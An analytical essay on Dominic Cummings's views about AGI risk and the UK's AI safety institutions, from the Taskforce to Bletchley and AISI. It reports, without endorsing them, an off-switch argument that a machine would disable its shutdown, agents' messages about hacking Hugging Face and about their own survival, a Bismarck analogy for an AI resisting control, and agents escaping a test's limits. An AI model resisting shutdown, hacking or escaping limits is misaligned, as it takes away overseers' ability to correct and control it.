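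Cummings puts the absence of an accidental nuclear war so far down to luck, and he could be right. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 70 years between the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 and his post would be about 50 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would be under 3 per cent. So the record is compatible with a serious risk, but hard to reconcile with a system quite as hopeless as the one he describes. Some of his "flukes" were cases where people doubted a warning and refused to act on it, and it is a little unfair to call their judgement luck.

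The comparison is also imperfect, because governments built the bomb while private companies lead in AI. Cummings regards the companies' lead as part of the problem. He complains that Whitehall let Google buy DeepMind, the London AI company, for "trivial money" without understanding its significance.

### Secrecy or openness

Cummings doubts that anybody could build AGI in secret, which would be the obvious response if it is as dangerous as the bomb. He would "bet a lot" that China and Russia have hacked DeepMind, and thinks it safest to assume that any dangerous breakthrough will leak almost at once. He also argues that secrecy shuts out people who might notice a mistake, a point he takes from the geneticists George Church and Kevin Esvelt. They argue that small teams working secretly on dangerous biology cannot predict the consequences of their work, and that people who understand the danger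 cannot warn them.

Internet engineers take the opposite approach to security. They publish their protocols, let outsiders attack them, and repair whatever breaks. But this works only if people can survive the failures. Cummings quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the few people then working on the alignment problem, who says that anyone building something smarter than themselves has to get it right the first time. Yudkowsky's example is an off switch. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it has been switched off. Its designers need it to neither remove the switch nor press it, even after it rewrites its own code.

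Cummings asks whether we are "snookered" on AGI. A secret project will probably leak, and it may contain errors that nobody outside can catch. An open project relies on trial and error, and the first serious error might leave no chance to correct it.

A laboratory can publish its tests and safety research while guarding the model itself. In the same post, Cummings approves of a similar approach by OpenAI, which in February 2019 described a new language model but held back the full version. He agreed with those who compared releasing it to publicising a software flaw before anyone has fixed it. He also thought a resourceful person could re-create the model for about $100,000. Holding it back therefore delayed wider access, which helps only if somebody makes progress on safety in the meantime.

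His proposed solution, which he calls a hypothesis, requires several changes at roughly the same time. Powerful people would have to work differently, which he thinks will happen only if an unusual group takes charge in a crisis or somebody changes the incentives. The world would need a new institution that people everywhere could trust, because he considers the United Nations "worse than useless" for this purpose. The public would have to pressure politicians, motivated by the gains from technology as well as by fear of it. To bring this about, he wants technical experts to ally with political renegades. He thinks the experts need the renegades because experts overrate prime ministers and wrongly assume that somebody clever near the top is already dealing with the danger.

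This is the least detailed part of the post. Cummings doesn't say whether the new institution would inspect laboratories, limit their computing power or build AGI itself. Nor does he explain how it would avoid the incentives that he thinks ruin every other bureaucracy. He admits that the plan sounds impractical and describes himself as "extremely non-expert but interested". Still, few people in British politics were writing about alignment in 2019, and he won some enthusiastic readers on the Effective Altruism Forum.

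### What a race would cost

Cummings then asks how much a government might spend. He starts from OpenAI's finding that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a roughly tenfold increase each year. Computing gets about ten times cheaper every five years, so the cost of these runs rises a little more slowly than the computing they use. An analyst he quotes estimated that the cost was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and that the largest experiment at the time, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. As an upper limit, the analyst used the Manhattan Project's share of US GDP, about 1 per cent, which by then was $200 billion.

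$200 billion is 20,000 times $10 million, or 4.3 factors of ten. At 1.1 to 1.4 years per factor, that increase takes 4.7 to 6.0 years, so a $200 billion experiment should have happened by about 2025.

Cummings thinks the limit is too low. He has studied General Groves's memoirs and says that theory, engineering and scarce materials, not money, held back the Manhattan Project. He thinks that if Washington came to see AI as a struggle for survival, a better guide would be the defence budget at the height of the Cold War, which would be at least five to eight times the limit, or $1 trillion to $1.6 trillion. But this would extend the exponential trend by only about 9 to 15 months, because the increase is less than a factor of ten.

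The trend did not last. No company is publicly known to have spent close to $200 billion on a single training run by 2026, and the largest runs of 2025 probably cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. The biggest American technology companies together put well over $200 billion into data centres and other capital in 2025, but that total can't be compared with the cost of one run because it also covers serving customers, ordinary cloud computing and thousands of smaller experiments. Cummings was right that such sums could be found, but he had expected a frightened state to provide them, and they came mainly from companies competing for business.

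The analyst also compared computing power with the brain. A middling estimate is that simulating a brain takes 10^18 operations per second. Simulating an 18-year childhood, or about 570 million seconds, would therefore take about 6 × 10^26 operations. The analyst expected the largest experiments to reach that level within 3.5 years. Cummings warns that many experts think the brain estimate could be too low by a factor of a thousand or more.

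A commenter on the post made a better objection to the comparison, which was that the engineers of the Manhattan and Apollo projects already knew the basic principles, so more people and better management could speed up the work, whereas nobody knew the principles of AGI. Two physicists whom Cummings trusts had told him something similar. They thought AGI probably needed dozens of ideas worthy of a Nobel Prize and was more likely 50 to 80 years away than 20. Cummings responds in the post that experts are bad at this kind of forecast. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one.

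One famous mistake doesn't show that experts usually expect breakthroughs too late. But Cummings needs only a modest chance that they do, because he is arguing for more work on safety, not for a particular arrival date. The commenter also called deep learning a dead end, but it is now the method behind the leading AI systems.

### China

In 2019 Cummings thought that China might find an edge over America within 15 years and "outthink" the Pentagon in management. He pointed to a Chinese government plan to catch up with America in AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030, and to an investment programme of about $150 billion. He was also struck that the Communist Party makes officials at its central school study systems engineering. The subject owes its prestige in China to Qian Xuesen, who trained in California and then led China's missile and space programmes. All this suggests that China is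 ambitious and interested in management, but not that its ministries manage projects better than the Pentagon does.

By 2023 he wanted Britain to spy on Chinese AI much more aggressively. He told Patel that a prime minister should be asking who runs China's equivalent of OpenAI and where Chinese intelligence keeps any secret data centre. He suggested luring key people into honey traps and blackmailing them. He thought MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's foreign intelligence and electronic surveillance agencies, could learn a great deal if ministers asked them. But he also thought ministers weren't interested and the agencies had been too cautious since the Iraq war.

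In November 2024 Sondhi asked Cummings about a plan from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wants America to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before China does. In Sondhi's summary, a two-year lead might be worth 20 or 50 years of ordinary progress, and America could then negotiate from strength. Aschenbrenner also argues that a comfortable lead would give America time to slow down for safety, which it would not have in a close race.

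Cummings replied that China would never wait for the negotiation. He argued that a government that hears a rival is about to make all its weapons irrelevant will take "extreme measures" to stop it, whatever the rival says about its good intentions. He added that leaders misread each other badly in 1914 and during the Cuban missile crisis, when they had far more time than the 20 minutes a nuclear warning might allow today. With advanced AI, they might not know whether the other side controlled its own systems. He would rather reduce tension over Taiwan, and had told Patel that a war over the island was "a completely insane idea".

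An exchange from 2019 helps explain why Cummings takes the danger of a preventive attack so seriously. A commenter had called the mathematician John von Neumann a monster for recommending an unprovoked nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. Cummings replied that survivors of a later nuclear war might well wish America had removed Stalin's regime before it had hydrogen bombs, and that it was not obvious to him that they would be wrong. Since he can see the case for striking a rival that is close to getting a decisive weapon, he has good reason to think China's leaders can also see it.

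Most of these positions fit together. A government can spy on a rival's AI to avoid a war, because good intelligence makes panic less likely. Blackmailing the rival's scientists is harder to reconcile with easing tension. Cummings also has no answer to Aschenbrenner's underlying worry. If an American lead would frighten China into extreme measures, a Chinese lead would presumably do the same to America. Avoiding this requires an agreement that both sides can check, and he has not explained how they could reach one.

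### The 2025 breach claim

In the Patel interview, Cummings also hinted at a scandal in which a government sent highly sensitive data through systems that turned out to belong to Chinese intelligence. He said the law probably stopped him from giving details.

In October 2025, Cummings told The Times that China had obtained "vast amounts" of extremely secret British data, including material from the intelligence services, and that officials had covered this up. According to the BBC's *Cabinet Office rejects Cummings' China breach claim*, he said the cabinet secretary had explained the problem to Johnson and others in 2020, and that some people in the room wondered if they had misunderstood. He said the breach had reached Strap, the system that restricts access to Britain's most sensitive secrets.

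The Cabinet Office denied that anyone had compromised the systems it uses for its most sensitive information. Ciaran Martin, who ran the National Cyber Security Centre until August 2020, called the Strap claim "categorically untrue". According to The Record's *'Categorically untrue' that China hacked UK intelligence systems, say officials*, he argued that the government builds and monitors its top-secret networks separately from ordinary ones. He also said his centre would have had to help respond to any such breach, and that it had run no such operation in 2020 or the years before.

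Others partly supported Cummings. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said "the gist" was correct. A senior Whitehall source ruled out a loss of Strap material, but said some sensitive information had gone to China in encrypted form and officials feared the Chinese could still have read it. In Bloomberg's *China Hackers Spied on UK for Over a Decade, Officials Say* (2025), unnamed officials described a long campaign that reached material marked "official-sensitive" and "secret", which are low and medium classifications.

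The leading guess about what Cummings meant involves a company rather than a hack. The Times said the breach was linked to a Chinese-owned firm in Britain's critical infrastructure. UK-China Transparency's *Global Switch* identifies the London data-centre business of that name as a likely candidate. Chinese investors bought 49 per cent of it in 2016 and took a majority in 2018. Australia budgeted A$200 million to move defence data out of the company's Australian buildings. Britain had no comparable public response. UK-China Transparency has not established that Global Switch handled secret British data and is still investigating.

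It seems likely that something serious happened and that officials briefed Johnson about it. The claim about Strap is much weaker, because Cummings moved between saying that "some Strap stuff" was compromised and saying that the whole system was, a much larger claim. The denials are also limited, because the Cabinet Office spoke only about its most sensitive systems. Cummings has offered to talk to a parliamentary inquiry, which would be a better place to settle the matter than a newspaper.

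His more general warning, that AI would expose badly defended government systems, has held up better. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told MPs that attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, which took its online services down. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not say how they had used it, and that Downing Street was more cautious, saying only that the speed of the attack suggested AI.

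### The posts of 2026

*#1 AI models, power, politics, and performance* (Cummings, April 2026) describes experiments in which Cummings gives AI models his 400-page chronology of Bismarck's career and sets them ten tasks. The tasks include checking its facts, looking at the diplomacy of 1862–66 as Austrian intelligence might have seen it, trying to settle historians' disputes about when Prussia and Austria mobilised, and applying lessons from Bismarck to Ukraine. He wants to know whether a model could argue the other side in a crisis meeting, detect a conspiracy, or pick out hidden facts that an intelligence agency would find valuable.

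The detailed results are behind the paywall, but Cummings says in the introduction that a paid version of the Claude or GPT models is more useful for political research than about 99 per cent of MPs. He had years of knowledge to help him guide the models and catch their mistakes, which a minister in a crisis would lack. Using 1866 as a test is also a problem because the models' training data includes Prussia's victory, while analysts in Vienna at the time didn't know who would win.

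The last experiment was to ask the models about an analogy Cummings had explained to Patel. Bismarck kept increasing his own freedom of action and treated every attempt to control him as an attack. For decades, his rivals tried and failed to constrain or remove him. Cummings compares him to an AI more capable than its overseers. Patel objected that the Kaiser did eventually dismiss Bismarck. Cummings replied that Bismarck was human and had grown old, and that Germany went downhill after he left. The analogy illustrates well why a clever agent might resist control without malice, but it can't establish that an AI will want what Bismarck wanted.

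By autumn Cummings had visited the San Francisco Bay Area to talk to people at the AI companies, and he thought a new phase had begun. *AI and power* (Cummings 2026), published on 30 October, starts with the hundreds of mathematical solutions that OpenAI had released on 6 October, many to important open problems. He complains that the BBC, the New York Times and other leading outlets did not cover them the next day. He also quotes messages that AI agents exchanged about hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and about their own survival. In 2019 he had quoted the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's warning that rational systems would tend to protect themselves. The messages fit that warning, although an agent's words are not a reliable guide to why it acts.

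Cummings expects more destruction than the optimists do. He thinks attempts by "the old regimes" to regulate AI will "probably generally do more harm than good". He hopes AI will speed up regime change, because he believes the present governments are leading their countries towards violence and war. He says he sympathises with people who are very hostile to each other, and calls his views "highly incoherent".

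He uses two kinds of example to argue against regulation. He told Sondhi that governments had failed to control research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after Covid, and that this problem was almost trivially simple compared with AI. In 2019 he complained that European privacy law, which he thought was meant to hurt Google and Facebook, had in some ways helped them. Only the privacy law is an example of regulation doing harm. The virus research shows governments regulating too little, which is a reason for better rules, perhaps written by different people.

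Cummings wants to replace the country's governing class, but that would take years even if everything went well, and he thinks AI is now changing the world within months. If he is right, the governments he despises will probably still be in charge when the most dangerous systems arrive. It therefore matters a good deal whether a small expert team can do useful work inside the old system, as Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce tried to do from 2023.

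## His part in Britain's turn toward AI safety

In June 2023 the British government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a new team, soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce, that would study the dangers of the most capable AI models. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Cummings had left Downing Street more than two years before Hogarth's appointment, but he had been telling people there to take AI seriously since 2019, and some of those he recruited kept working on the subject.

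Cummings mostly recalls how little interest he found. He told Patel that he wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Downing Street to get people to pay attention to AI, and that in 2019–20 this seemed "extremely eccentric". In the *Q&A*, he says that people still found an interest in AI eccentric when he published his job advertisement in January 2020, and that the mainstream began "suddenly updating" after ChatGPT and GPT-4. If so, Westminster came to take AI seriously because of OpenAI's products rather than his efforts.

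He did have some access to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the Taskforce. The index to the *Q&A* lists an update on superintelligence, alignment and power from March 2023, a month before the government announced money for the team. It also lists a January 2024 statement about "secret meetings" between the two men, which The Times had reported on New Year's Eve. They had discussed whether Cummings would return to Downing Street to deal with "deep state and technology", but he did not. He had wanted Sunak as chancellor in February 2020, but the reasons he gives are not about AI. He says Sunak could run the Treasury and would share its figures with Downing Street. Sunak knew Cummings and was willing to listen to him, so Cummings may have influenced AI policy, but this evidence does not come close to showing that he did.

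### People and methods that carried over

Cummings knew Hogarth's work by March 2019, when he published a post recommending "AI nationalism", an essay in which Hogarth argued that progress in machine learning would lead states to compete over AI. Hogarth had also co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and in April 2023 he warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI". A government that wanted someone who knew the industry and was worried about it could therefore have found him without Cummings's help.

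James Phillips, a neuroscientist, is a more direct link. He came to Downing Street through the "weirdos and misfits" advertisement and advised there for two and a half years. Cummings told Patel that he brought a young scientist called James, almost certainly Phillips, to a biosecurity meeting in summer 2020 without saying who he was. Officials assured Cummings that the dangers he was asking about were impossible or ten years away. James then said he had personally done nearly all of these things in the laboratory in the past two or three years.

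Phillips and his colleagues also talked to AI researchers. In The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023), he wrote that people at tech companies believed they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened because their systems were doing things they couldn't understand or predict. Most of these conversations probably took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so at least a few people in Downing Street had heard the warnings directly from researchers before the subject became fashionable.

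Phillips and three co-authors wrote a report on AI that the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published together in June 2023. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) came too late to have prompted the Taskforce's creation, because the government had committed an initial £100 million to it in April. The report could at most have affected what the team did next. Another of Cummings's recruits, the AI researcher Logan Graham, later went to Anthropic, where he led the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

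The taskforce's methods also look like those Cummings favoured. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, which uses the team's original name, promised it the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In his first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth said that 10DS was helping to provide the computing power his researchers needed, and he praised his director, the civil servant Ollie Ilott, for "'General Groves' energy". Many people besides Cummings admire Groves, so that phrase is weak evidence of his influence. But 10DS existed because of Cummings, and so, to a large extent, did ARIA. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and helped to organise the summit.

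When Hogarth arrived, the science department that housed his team had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with three years' experience in frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of such experience in total. Years of experience don't measure what a team has achieved, but this was remarkably quick hiring for Whitehall, especially of people Hogarth described as some of the hardest in the world to recruit.

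Unlike the Vaccine Taskforce, Hogarth's team managed this under ordinary rules, with the same Treasury controls as the rest of government and the department's permanent secretary answerable for its spending. In the Patel interview, which he and Patel seem to have recorded around the time of Hogarth's report, Cummings said a prime minister who accepts the way Whitehall works can't make anything happen, and gave Sunak as his example. Hogarth's team is a counterexample, but a small one, because hiring researchers is much easier than buying and delivering vaccines for a whole country.

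### Why Sunak acted in 2023

The most obvious explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressed Sunak, and that the people who made such systems then told him they were dangerous. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes how the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street in May 2023. According to the New Statesman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat.

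The May meeting may explain how the government used the £100 million, though not the funding itself, which came first. In April ministers wanted the Taskforce to seize AI's "extraordinary opportunities" as well as make it safe. By June they called safety research a key focus for the coming months and had a summit to prepare.

A week after that summit, Clifford explained Sunak's reasoning to a House of Commons committee. GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished in summer 2022, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on models released in 2024. More spending reliably produced more capable models, but even a model's developers couldn't predict what it would be able to do, and almost anyone would be able to use it. Sunak therefore wanted governments to meet before the new models arrived. Cummings had made a similar argument from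 the growth of computing power in 2019, but Clifford had invested in new technology for 12 years and had little need of Cummings's blog to learn about it.

All this explains why governments became interested in 2023, but not why Britain moved first, since every government could see ChatGPT. Having DeepMind in London helped, as did Sunak's own enthusiasm. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, treats the summit as a personal bet by the prime minister.

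Cummings may have helped at this point too. He had left behind a data team, a research agency and a network of advisers who already took the dangers seriously, so Sunak didn't have to start from nothing and Britain could act more quickly. None of these documents shows that Cummings persuaded Sunak to act, and the decision can be explained without his influence.

### What Bletchley achieved

Clifford told the committee that in the summer he would have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda, but the summit achieved more than that. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. They agreed to commission a report on the state of the science from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, modelled partly on the work of the UN's climate panel. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models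 for the most extreme risks before release. Two more summits would follow.

Clifford admitted the declaration had to stay "relatively high-level". China took no part in the agreement on testing. Clifford said this was the plan from the start, because Chinese and Western AI companies sell to separate markets and Britain doesn't cooperate with China on security. His explanation is reasonable, but the agreement still left out the relationship that worries Cummings most. In 2019 Cummings had wanted a new institution that people everywhere could trust, and Bletchley produced only a scientific report and a timetable of meetings.

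He had also hoped that leaving the EU would push Britain into new kinds of international cooperation. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) calls the summit "something of a coup" for Sunak, because few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected the world to let Britain lead on AI. This gives some support to Cummings's hope, although the EU treaties would not have stopped Britain from holding a conference as a member.

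### Too close to the companies?

Critics complained that the Taskforce depended on the companies it was supposed to examine. They also thought effective altruists had too much influence on it and had turned its attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

They had reason to ask, since Hogarth's early recruits included people from DeepMind and Microsoft. Paul Christiano, who sat on the advisory board, had run an alignment team at OpenAI. Three of the outside organisations Hogarth brought in, ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, had links to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism. People have also moved from government to AI companies. In *Business appointment application* (2025), ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, considered a request from Sunak to become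 a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. This is not evidence that he favoured the company in 2023, but it does little to reassure anyone who already thought the relationship too friendly.

Phillips supported the Taskforce but offered some of the best criticism. He pointed out that companies liked to choose who evaluated their models, and that the evaluations took place only after a model existed, so they did nothing to slow the race. He feared that without binding rules, the companies would in effect write their own tests. He wanted an independent body to properly audit each new generation of models before its release. He also suggested limiting the computing power used in training, and perhaps creating an international laboratory so that no single company controlled development. Cummings now seems to want much less regulation than this.

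Hogarth answered that, without a neutral third party, the companies would be "marking their own homework". An article on PoliticsHome argued that governments had lacked the skills to understand these systems, and that the Taskforce could now work with the companies as an equal. Clifford added that companies can't test properly for the worst cyber and biological threats because they lack governments' secret knowledge of them. Hogarth had also agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. As for present harms, the summit had sessions on bias and election interference, and Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks.

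This is a good defence of the staff, because in 2023 almost everyone who knew how to test a frontier model had worked for one of the companies or for a small group of nonprofits, and a team without such connections couldn't have done the job. The same argument is a weaker defence of the arrangement, because the companies had agreed to the testing voluntarily, and examiners who need a company's goodwill to see its next model have a reason not to annoy it.

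### From Taskforce to institute

On the second day of the summit, the UK government put the Taskforce on a "permanent footing" as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with Hogarth still as chair. The institute survived Labour's victory in 2024. In February 2025 Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. This partly settled the argument about present harms, though not as many of the critics wanted.

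AISI tests models for dangerous abilities, publishes software that others can use for such tests, and pays for outside research on alignment. Jade Leung, who joined it from OpenAI in October 2023, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, according to UKTN (2025). AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has since left and now has his own nonprofit, Resolution. He told Reed (2026) that he expects superintelligence within roughly two to three years, and that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans for controlling it will work.

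In July 2026 Andy Burnham reorganised all this on his first day as prime minister. He gave AI a higher rank in government than ever before and abolished the science department that AISI belonged to. Raconteur calls the two decisions contradictory. In the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, he announced another AI Taskforce. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during Covid, whom Cummings had consulted in January 2020 about forecasting crises. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. The taskforce's job is to direct the government's whole AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and better public services.

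AI safety remains a concern for MPs. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, asked Narayan about several OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July.

### Has Whitehall absorbed it?

Cummings expects Whitehall to absorb or dismantle teams like Hogarth's. One of his historical examples is R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran Britain's scientific intelligence in the Second World War. Cummings (2025) says Whitehall "vandalised the successful system immediately after the war" and recommends the story to people interested in AI safety.

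So far AISI has fared better. It has outlasted two prime ministers and its own parent department, and survived a change of governing party. Even 10DS, the data team, is a mixed case by Cummings's own account. He writes in the *Q&A* that Liz Truss tried to get rid of it and that officials moved it into the Cabinet Office, but also that it survived and "has done much outstanding work".

Cummings could reply that AISI was absorbed, since it became a permanent part of a department and ministers narrowed its remit. But Hogarth's team belonged to a department from the start, and Sunak made it permanent so that it would last. If permanence counts as absorption and closure counts as dismantling, no outcome could prove Cummings wrong. A fairer test is whether the institute can still hire specialists and get access to models before release. It kept attracting people from the leading laboratories after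 2023, which counts against his view. Irving's departure is weak evidence for it, because good researchers also leave institutions that are working well.

Burnham's taskforce may be a better test of the prediction. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* attributes the Vaccine Taskforce's success partly to clear, measurable aims, a protected budget and powers across several departments. Vallance and Narayan have a much vaguer assignment. Narayan also splits his time between the enlarged business department and the Cabinet Office, the part of Whitehall Cummings most wants to close.
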